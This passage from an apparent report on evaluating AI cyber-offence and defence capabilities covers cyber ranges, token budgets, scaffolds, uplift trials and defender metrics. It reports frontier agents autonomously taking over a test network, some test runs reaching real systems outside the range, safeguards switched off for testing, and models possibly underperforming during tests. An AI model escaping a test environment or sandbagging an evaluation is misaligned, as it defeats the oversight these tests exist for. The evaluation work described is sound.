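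Ten attempts are too few to measure moderate improvements. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, later discussed a 60% success rate, "if confirmed", on what appears to be The Last Ones. If this was 6 of 10 attempts by a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved after further training), successes doubled from 3 to 6. Two equally strong checkpoints with nine successes in twenty attempts between them would split those successes at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. With forty attempts each, a gap at least as large as 30% versus 60% would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. An evaluator who can run only ten attempts should compare steps and times as well as completions.

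Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial site, where computers control physical equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete it in AISI's April test. AISI warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so the test did not measure its ability on the rest. Any range with a fixed order of steps has this problem, which evaluators can avoid by starting some attempts partway along the route. Tech Jack Solutions mentions a later completion of an industrial range, presumably Cooling Tower, but this is weak evidence.

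Neither range had active defenders or the security tools that many companies run, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks to which the attacker already has access. It also predicted that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy was AISI's attempt at a much harder test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that the network's corporate, management and research sections are each a separate "forest". In Microsoft's directory software, a forest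 has its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest doesn't automatically control the research forest.

The other protections are ones a careful company would use. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, which keeps their passwords off the ordinary ones. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Either method reveals tampering, and encryption also prevents an intruder from reading intercepted messages. Staff use a single sign-on system, and security software runs on the machines.

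The agents had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the built-in administrator account of the research domain. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an article from a Romanian news site, notes that an attacker can reuse this hash as a credential. The hash also makes scoring easy, because it only requires checking whether the submitted string matches.

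GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the hash in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra recovered it in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the test infrastructure cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was already strong enough to solve it. The designers' forecast was wrong even though they had built every machine on the network themselves, which suggests that expert judgement is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve a range with no planted route.

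The Astra models' perfect records cover too few runs to prove near-certain success, but the difference between either model and Sol is far too large to be luck, unless AISI gave Sol only one or two attempts. Zero Energy was too hard for Sol and too easy for the Astra models, so the completion rate can't measure how much stronger they are.

All of these runs were also attacks on the same network. If every run depended on one weakness, the designers could fix it, and the result might fall from 12 out of 12 to 0 out of 12. One run on each of twelve different networks would be better evidence about companies in general, but the networks would take far longer to build. A quicker compromise would be to fix whatever the agents exploited and run the test again.

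AISI also reported behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. Some of this behaviour may be due to the range rather than the models. An agent can get far along a planted route by recognising familiar weaknesses, but it has to do research when the network has no such route. Sol's failures on the same network are better evidence that the models themselves had improved.

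### What the test conditions leave open

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about the models, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the results, and AISI tried none of them to the limit. But the models might succeed less often against real companies, because several conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended, or easier than a real company's network might be.

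The most important caveat is the misconfigured router. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI describing the result as "a position of assumed compromise". Security testers use this term when they start by assuming that an intruder has already got past the outer defences. The agents still had to take over protected services and cross into the research domain. But they skipped the first stage of the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would get in from outside.

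The agents showed skill in exploiting the misconfigured router. They noticed the mistake and used it without a hint, finding a route that Zero Energy's designers had missed, and real companies misconfigure routers too. But the runs don't support the claim that the agents broke into a hardened network from outside, because one of the network's main barriers wasn't working. Companies with a properly configured router can't infer their own risk from these runs. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside, which would measure the two stages separately.

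The second condition is the lack of a response team. Even the faster model's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and a security team could do a lot in that time if it noticed the intrusion early. Whether it would notice is unknown, since an agent might set off dozens of alarms in the first hour or none until the last. An evaluator could investigate this without hiring a team by recording the time of every alarm. A first serious alarm two hours into a 15-hour run would leave defenders 13 hours to act, while one ten minutes before the end would leave them too little time to make much difference.

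AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard. This feature keeps login secrets in a separate, protected part of a machine, so that an intruder who controls the machine can't simply read them and use them elsewhere. It relies on virtualisation (the technique that lets one computer run several isolated systems), and it did not work well on machines that were already virtual. Simulating the network therefore weakened its defences, and the same may be true of other ranges built this way. We can't tell from the success rates how much this helped the agents. It may have helped a great deal if they moved between machines with stolen login secrets, but very little if they relied on flaws in the services. AISI could find out by running part of the range on physical computers with the protections on.

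The network's patches were also at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Many real companies are further behind, but Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies to patch within hours. A company that did so would be a harder target.

Some differences from real networks could make Zero Energy either easier or harder to attack. It is small, has no real users, and contains none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in a company. An agent on a larger network has more to search, but also more neglected machines to find. Zero Energy also runs entirely on the company's own premises, while AISI notes that most organisations use cloud services to manage identities and security. Results on Zero Energy can't show whether an agent that can take over a Windows domain would be better or worse at attacking a cloud account.

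Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The evidence supports a claim of that strength, because the two Astra models got from an internal foothold to full control of the most sensitive part of a test network without help, and that network had better controls than many companies have.

### Two meanings of "hardened"

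GPT-6 Astra succeeded on a network that AISI calls hardened but failed against targets that Irregular calls fully hardened. These results are compatible if AISI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened".

Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges are mostly attacks on single products, such as a phone, a router or a database. For a product, "fully hardened" most naturally means a current version with every protection switched on, and an attacker has to defeat each layer of protection. AISI uses "hardened" for a whole network whose accounts, permissions and connections follow good practice. An attacker on such a network needs only one workable route, and may go around a strong machine.

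For example, suppose an agent must defeat four layers of defense to break into a hardened phone, and has a 50% chance of defeating each. It would succeed 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). Suppose the same agent also attacks a hardened network with 20 services, each with a 5% chance of containing a weakness that would let it take over the network. It would succeed 64% of the time (1 minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). These numbers are invented, and real layers and services are not independent, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

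This probably explains only part of the disagreement. The agents on Zero Energy studied protocols and operating systems closely, so they seem to have done more than find a careless permission. The machines were also easier to attack than "fully hardened" suggests, because AISI had turned off some protections and the patches were older. It would help to know whether the agents used unknown flaws in current products or weaknesses in how AISI set them up. If they used unknown flaws, Zero Energy and Irregular's challenges measure similar skills, and the different results need another explanation, such as the time limit or the scaffold.

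A hardened product can also be easier or harder to attack depending on where the attacker starts. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra combined several flaws in a "hardened operating system" to go from an account with no special permissions to full control of the machine. That is a serious result, but Astra already had an account. An attacker trying to break in from the internet would face additional barriers.

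The word "hardened" is loose enough that Mathur's article uses it for Zero Energy in one place and calls the same network "weakly defended" in another, although AISI used the second phrase to describe The Last Ones. Marlow Freight could fairly call its network hardened after spending a weekend closing unused services, even if its booking site still let intruders in. Readers can compare two targets only if the testers publish the conditions they mean by "hardened".

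### Isolating the test

An evaluator who tells an agent to attack systems in a range must also keep it from attacking anything outside. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that some of AISI's test runs have reached real systems. A range therefore needs to be completely disconnected from the internet, with monitoring that the agent can't alter and a way to stop every run at once.

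AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and monitored the models' actions separately. One barrier isn't enough. Skilled designers spent five months on the network and still left a gap at the router between the outer and inner parts. A similar mistake in the barrier around the range would have given the agents a way out. The evaluator should therefore attack that barrier before the first run and keep real passwords and other working credentials off every machine the agent can reach.

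Isolating the range from the internet makes the test less realistic, because the agent can't download a tool, read an online manual or look up a recently published flaw, as a real attacker would. This may be one reason the Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. An evaluator can partly compensate by copying manuals and standard tools onto a machine inside the range, but then has to decide which ones a realistic attacker would have.

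## Choosing the budget, tools and human help a tested system gets

Copying manuals and tools into a range is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can in a test. The token budget, the number of attempts, the scaffold, the safeguards and any human help can each change a score as much as switching to a new model would.

### A score as a point on a curve

An agent that fails a task after two million tokens may be unable to do it, or may have run out of tokens. To find out which, the evaluator can let every attempt run up to a much larger cap and record how many tokens each successful attempt had used when it found the flag. Plotting the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count gives a curve, and a published score is the success rate at one point on that curve.

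AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests of this kind that AISI and Irregular ran on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the agent's loop. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so both used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run to make room for more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond their ability. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones.

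AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 takes log₂(25), or 4.64, doublings, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.64, or about 5.4 points. With the budget B in millions of tokens:

success rate in % = 5 + 5.4 · log₂(B / 2)

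This gives about 17.5% at 10 million tokens. To reach 50%, the model would need about 650 million tokens, 13 times the largest budget in the example. The formula eventually gives impossible results above 100%, so it is safer for estimating results between two measured budgets than for predicting beyond them.

In July 2026 AISI reported a wider study of seven benchmarks covering security, software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe testing up to 12 models, with five attempts per task in each condition. For security, they reused earlier AISI data on The Last Ones and on 71 CTF tasks, which had a cap of 50 million tokens.

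Extra tokens helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising budgets above those typical of published tests added about 12 points on hard mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on one set of software tasks and almost nothing on medical questions. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the study, suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. The software tasks also allow checking, but their usual budget was already as high as 16 million tokens, which may be why extra tokens added so little.

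McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. But two extra successes in that last doubling are enough for a model to count as still improving, because the threshold is equivalent to 0.3 percentage points per doubling, or about one success in 355 attempts (71 tasks, five attempts each). The 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens are better evidence that a larger budget matters.

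AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later found plateaus for two of five models, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. Their study used a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI reports finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

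### How the budget changes horizons and trends

A time horizon depends on success rates, so it also rises with the budget. AISI estimates that one recent model's 80% horizon grew from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million. Although the tests were very different, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by similar amounts, 50% to 60% in AISI's data and about 70% in Lyptus's.

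Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens.

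Unless AISI has added longer tasks, the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the narrow suite's 12-hour limit.

The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI finds the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. These times are roughly consistent with AISI's figure, since a 60% steeper trend would shorten 67 to 91 days to 42 to 57.

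But AISI's earlier estimate, at the same cap of 2.5 million tokens, was 4.7 months, or about 143 days. The doubling time at the small budget had therefore already become much shorter, probably because the two estimates used different models. The earlier estimate started in late 2024 and left out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both beat the trend, while the July estimate covers only the past year and includes GPT-5.5. Comparing 4.7 months with 40 to 50 days would suggest that the larger budget makes progress look three times as fast, but a comparison of the same models gives about 1.6 times. Even that figure depends on a small number of models and on horizons near the limit of the suite. The evidence that small budgets hide some progress is much stronger than the evidence for that exact figure.

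### Cost per success

A larger budget produces more successes but costs more. To account for both, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If an average attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c / p.

Irregular reports that a model solved a challenge about a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On a challenge that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many criminals could afford to keep trying.

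The argument is sound, but estimates from so few successes can be badly wrong. One success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%. If that is where the figure came from, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

A very low or very high cap can raise the cost per success. With a very low cap, almost no attempt has time to succeed, so nearly all the money goes on failures. With a very high cap, attempts that went wrong early keep running and add to the bill until they reach it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a copy of Marlow Freight's booking site, tokens cost $1 per million, and each success comes just as the attempt reaches one of the caps below.

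| Cap per attempt | Successes in 100 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| 5 million | 8 | $494 | $62 |
| 10 million | 20 | $954 | $48 |
| 20 million | 28 | $1,754 | $63 |
| 50 million | 32 | $3,914 | $122 |

Raising the cap from 5 to 10 million tokens adds 12 successes for $460, or $38 each. That is less than the average cost per success so far, so the average falls. Raising it from 20 to 50 million adds four more for $2,160, or $540 each, and the average rises. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in their data on difficult challenges. AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget. This works well for getting successes cheaply, but poorly for finding the limit of what an agent can do. In the example, an evaluator using this method would set the cap at 10 million tokens and report a success rate of 20%,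 although the agent can reach at least 32%.

An evaluator should also calculate cost per success separately for each task. If an agent attempts two tasks equally often at $1 per attempt, and always solves the first but never the second, its average cost per success is $2. But an attacker would pay $1 for a success on the first task and could not get one on the second at any price.

If every attempt fails, the total spent still gives a probable lower limit on the cost per success. After n failures in a row, the success rate is very probably below 3/n (the usual 95% limit), so the cost per success is very probably more than a third of the total spent. A tester who stops after spending $2 has shown only that a success probably costs more than about 70 cents, while one who stops after $10,000 has shown that it probably costs more than about $3,300. This assumes independent attempts and applies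 only to the scaffold and cap the tester used.

Cost per success is least useful when a defender can notice the attacker and lock them out. Suppose each attempt on Marlow has a 10% chance of success, a 20% chance that the contractor notices and locks the attacker out permanently, and a 70% chance that nothing happens. At $5 per attempt, the cost per success in an unguarded test would be $50. Against the real company, the attacker would have a two-in-three chance of being locked out before succeeding, however much money they had. Irregular accepts this limitation and recommends the measure mainly for cases where attackers try many targets and lose little when they fail.

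### A procedure for choosing a budget

The right budget depends on whose attack the test is meant to represent. A lone criminal with $500 and a government agency would use very different amounts of compute. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which attacker or defender the test represents and how much they could spend on one target.
2. Take a sample of tasks that includes the hardest ones. Run each at least five times with the largest cap the evaluator can afford, and record the tokens used at each success.
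3. Plot the success rate against the logarithm of the budget.
4. Check the last doubling. If the success rate is still rising, raise the cap, or publish the score as a lower bound.
5. Calculate the cost per success at several caps.
6. Fix one cap for all the systems in the comparison, then publish it with the whole curve.

AISI's illustrative model would fail the check in step 4 by a wide margin, because it gains more than 5 points in the last doubling.

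Many evaluators can afford to run long attempts. AISI paid around $10 on average for an attempt capped at 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600 per model. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

A curve taken from long runs may be slightly off as an estimate of how an agent would do with a small budget. An agent that knows it has only two million tokens might skip a slow search and try the most promising route first. If the small budget is the one that matters, the evaluator should run some attempts with that limit and tell the agent about it.

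### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

The scaffold determines whether an agent can make good use of its tokens. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran four agents with each of three Claude models on 17 new CTF challenges worth 7,700 points in total. With Sonnet 4.5, a commercial security agent scored 4,900 points and Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 4,600. The other two agents were designed for CTFs, but did clearly worse than these two when using the stronger models. They gave the model a fixed set of tools or unfamiliar versions of ordinary commands, while the better agents let it type commands directly and install whatever it needed.

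The model mattered at least as much as the scaffold. Averaged over the four agents, Sonnet 4.5 solved 49% of the challenges, Opus 4.1 solved 35% and the small Haiku 3.5 solved 15%. The commercial agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it ran on Haiku. A good scaffold therefore can't make up for a weak model. Testing a strong model with a poor scaffold can still miss much of what the model can do.

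Published results often make it impossible to tell whether the model or its scaffold improved. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a large jump on private challenges where success had been near zero, but it tested newer models in improved scaffolds. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports that about $36 of computing was enough to raise an agent's success rate on an older CTF suite by over 40%. That suite uses problems from a contest for school pupils, so the gain may not carry over to hard targets. When Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex, it acknowledged that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's upper limit. A low score from a single scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

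The evaluator can also spend a budget on one long attempt or on several short ones. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). METR's repeated runs mostly had the same outcome, which suggests that the real gain is smaller. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into ten attempts raised the average from 66% to 72% on a set of command-line tasks, but this helped only at large budgets, and the newest models benefited least. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on one packing puzzle, with 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones. Neither result comes from security tasks, so an evaluator would have to try several splits.

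Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to recognise success. In a CTF, the scoring program confirms it, and an intruder in a real network usually finds out quickly whether a password works. An agent searching for unknown flaws might produce ten reports, only one of them correct, without indicating which. The evaluator should count a success only if the agent can identify it or the attacker in question could check all ten reports.

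### Refusals and safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. If a model refuses to attack a test machine, the scoring program records a failure, just as it would if the model had tried and failed. A model that refuses half the tasks and solves the rest scores 50%, the same as one that attempts them all and solves half.

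Testers therefore often switch safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy. The result shows what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, or what a trusted customer could do with fewer restrictions. Switching safeguards off also makes models easier to compare, because developers set different safeguards and change them over time. Outside security, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices carried out laboratory tasks and the models ran without safety classifiers.

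A test without safeguards overstates what an ordinary user could do with the public product. The best solution is to run the same tasks with and without safeguards, because the difference between the scores shows how much protection the safeguards provide. A model may also perform below its ability during a test, so low scores are less reliable than high ones.

### Measuring people who work with AI

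Many attackers will be people using AI for help, and a test of the agent alone doesn't measure what they can do. An uplift study compares people who have AI with similar people who don't, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated.

AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted security challenges that formed three complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, but on the easiest one AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among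 those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that AI gave no help. If about half the participants were novices, each group had only about 40 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between groups would be roughly 20 points either way. A study this small could easily miss a real uplift of 18 points.

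Refusals also reduced the measured uplift. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. Tang and colleagues found that 91% of such refusals in their competition happened to people with little experience using AI. Safeguards may therefore slow novices much more than experts, who know how to phrase a legitimate technical request.

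The results were soon outdated. When RAND repeated the test with an agent, using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20. A person stepped in only when a process hung. Both the models and their role had changed, from a chatbot that advises a person to an agent that does the work, so the two studies can't show which change mattered more. RAND also saw one model build on progress that a different model had left on a target. Testers should therefore reset every machine between attempts, or a later agent may get credit for an earlier one's work.

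Tang and colleagues compared agents with people who had AI help. They held a 24-hour competition at a university and studied 41 of the 95 participants, who could use a chat assistant with the same Claude models as the agents. The agents got up to three attempts per challenge, and with Sonnet 4.5 the spending limits were $3, $5 and $10. The commercial agent scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used roughly $95 of computing.

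In this contest the people seem to have limited what the models could do. Participants often pasted in a whole challenge and asked for the answer, and many ran the suggested commands without checking them. Those with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their exchanges, and those with less in 27%. But most participants were undergraduates, and the study did not randomly assign them to work with or without AI. It shows that a good agent can beat most student teams, but not that human help would make the same agent worse. A skilled operator who corrects an agent only when it gets stuck might beat both the agent alone and the student teams.

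Larger competitions can be harder to interpret. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by the security contest company Hack The Box, compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human teams on 36 challenges in November 2025. Among all active participants, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, it was only 1.7 times as high, which suggests that human teams that solved nothing probably accounted for much of the larger gap. The teams also chose whether to use AI.

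Evaluators who test people working with AI should report who did what. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of play in their competition study: a person working with AI throughout, an agent working alone, and a hybrid of the two. Evaluators could also report how many messages the person sent and how many hours they spent, because an hour of an expert's time may cost more than all the tokens the AI used.

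### Rules for a fair comparison

Equal conditions for two systems can mean several things, each suited to a different question. For example, two hypothetical models, P and Q, might cost $1 and $4 per million tokens, respectively.

| Rule | Question it answers | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens: 10 million each, same scaffold | Which model does more with the same amount of text? | 20% | 30% |
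| Equal money: $40 per attempt | Which is the better buy for someone with a fixed budget? | 32% | 30% |
| Each at its best: own scaffold, large budget, safeguards off | What could a well-funded group achieve with each? | 36% | 45% |
| As sold: default settings, safeguards on | What could an ordinary customer do? | 15% | 4% |

Q leads under two of the rules and P under the other two, although neither model has changed. P's narrow lead at equal spending comes from its lower price, since the same budget buys 40 million tokens for P but only 10 million for Q. A price cut for Q could reverse that result, so evaluators who compare systems at equal spending should also publish the token counts.

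Giving systems equal token budgets is the best rule for tracking progress across model generations, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. Budgets can be matched by a simple token count or a weighted one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens by approximate cost. Output counts twice as much as new input, and cached input, which is text the system has already processed and stored, counts a tenth as much. For example, an agent that uses 9 million cached tokens, half a million new input tokens and half a million output tokens has a weighted total of 2.4 million. An agent that uses 4 million cached tokens, 4 million new input tokens and 2 million output tokens has a weighted total of 8.4 million, which is 3.5 times as much, although both agents used 10 million tokens by a simple count.

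Readers often can't tell which rule a tester followed. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on benchmark results and found that 69% didn't state a token limit and 93% didn't state a cost limit.

Two systems that would face each other should usually each be tested at their best, because a real opponent will use its own tools and has no reason to match the other side's budget. This rule is also the easiest to apply unfairly. If experts spend a month improving P's scaffold and nobody spends more than an afternoon on Q's, the result partly reflects the experts' work. The evaluator should allow the same number of expert days for each system, let each team choose its own scaffold, and freeze both systems before anyone sees the test tasks.

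## Testing defence

An agent that breaks into a network can prove it by submitting a flag or a password hash, while a defender has no comparable proof. A defender succeeds if the attacker gets nothing and the business keeps running, but an attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. If an agent guards Marlow Freight for ten nights and nobody steals the payroll, the agent may have defended well, the attackers may have been unskilled, or nobody may have attacked.

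An evaluator can separate these explanations by running the same attacker against the same network with no defender, and subtracting:

P(A reaches G | no defender, B, T) − P(A reaches G | D, B, T)

If an attacker reaches Marlow's payroll in 40% of unguarded attempts and 10% of guarded ones, the defender prevented three-quarters of the thefts. But if the attacker reaches it in only 5% of unguarded attempts, a defender that does nothing will record a 95% success rate.

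### Five measures and how to game them

No single measure is enough, because a useless defender can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | What the evaluator records | Bad defender that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | Share of flaws where the exploit now fails and the software still works | One that blocks only the tester's own exploit |
| Time to detect | Time from the first hostile action to the first correct alarm | One that raises an alarm every minute |
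| Time to contain | Time from that alarm until the attacker can get no further | One that disconnects every machine |
| False alarms | Harmless events that the defender treats as attacks | One that never raises an alarm |
| Availability | Share of the time that services work for their users | One that does nothing |

Take the faulty upload form on Marlow's booking site. A patch that rejects every upload stops the exploit and also stops the bookings. A patch that rejects only files identical to the tester's exploit keeps the bookings and leaves the flaw. The evaluator therefore has to try several variants of the exploit and then run the site's ordinary tests. (The AI Cyber Challenge, an American government contest, also checked that patched software still worked.)

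Average detection time can mislead if it includes only the intrusions that the defender noticed. A defender that spots half the intrusions after ten minutes and misses the rest has an average of ten minutes. One that spots every intrusion after an hour looks six times slower, but it is much better if the attacker needs six hours to reach the payroll. It is safer to report the share of intrusions that the defender contained before the attacker reached the goal.

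False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigation agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases derived from real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the true incidents and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Suppose Marlow's security software raises 200 alarms a day, of which two are real. The agent would pass on both real alarms on most days, along with about 53 false ones. The contractor would have 55 alarms to check instead of 200, but more than nine in ten would still be false.

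A detection rate published without a false-alarm rate is little evidence of how well a defence works, because software that flagged every event would detect 100% of malicious activity. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes an American official's claim that the Army's AI monitoring platform detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, but gives no false-alarm rate.

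### When doing nothing wins

One way to combine the measures is to penalise both intrusions and downtime in a single score. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) did this on a simulated network of 37 machines. An automated attacker had two hours, and the defender could switch off a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. Each machine added to the penalty for as long as the attacker controlled it or the defender had disabled it.

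Nyberg and colleagues compared automated defenders with five people experienced in reading security logs. One automated defender followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert, and two had learned by trial and error in a simulator. None was a language model. The table gives the average total cost with simulated staff at work on the network. A lower cost is better.

| Defender | Attacker heading straight for payroll | Attacker exploring widely |
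|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, with false alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker heading for payroll, every automated defender did worse than no defender. The fixed rule roughly halved the damage, from 2,883 to 1,479, but added 8,046 in downtime. Much of that downtime came from false alarms that the simulated staff set off by doing ordinary work. The five human defenders did about as well as no defender in this case and far better than anything else against the exploring attacker, though five people are too few for a precise estimate.

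The ranking also depends on how heavily damage and downtime are weighted. The best automated defender reduced the damage from the payroll attacker by 1,228 but added 4,157 in downtime, so damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much before that defender was worth switching on. A hospital and a bank would weight the two differently and could reasonably choose different defenders from the same results.

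### Twenty-three matches between identical agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 attack-defence contests on a Hack The Box platform. In each, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team ran an attacking agent and a defending agent at the same time, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access from the start, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services running.

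Twelve of the matches were draws. In ten of the other eleven, the two teams were level on flags and the one with less downtime won.

With two teams in each of the 23 matches, there were 46 deployments. The attackers gained access in 13 of them (28.3%), meaning they could log in or run commands on the opponent's machine. The defenders' success rate depends on what counts as success. Balassone and colleagues report three of the rates below, and the other two follow from their match-by-match results.

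| What counts as successful defence | Deployments | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody got in | 33 | 71.7% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Nobody got in, and services stayed fully up | 18 | 39.1% |
| The defender patched a flaw, and services stayed fully up | 11 | 23.9% |
| All three | 7 | 15.2% |

In 11 of the 18 deployments where nobody got in and the services stayed up, the defender had patched nothing, so the attacker must have failed for some other reason. Without a run against an undefended machine, we can't tell how many of the other seven attacks also failed for reasons unrelated to patching.

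Patching also did not visibly reduce intrusions. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 others (24%). Some machines probably had obvious flaws that both sides found, and a patch could come too late or fix one flaw and leave another, so the higher rate doesn't mean patching did harm. But whether a defender patched at least one flaw is clearly a poor measure of safety. Defenders that patched something also lost points for downtime more often (14 of 25, compared with 7 of the 21 that didn't). According to Balassone and colleagues, defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login.

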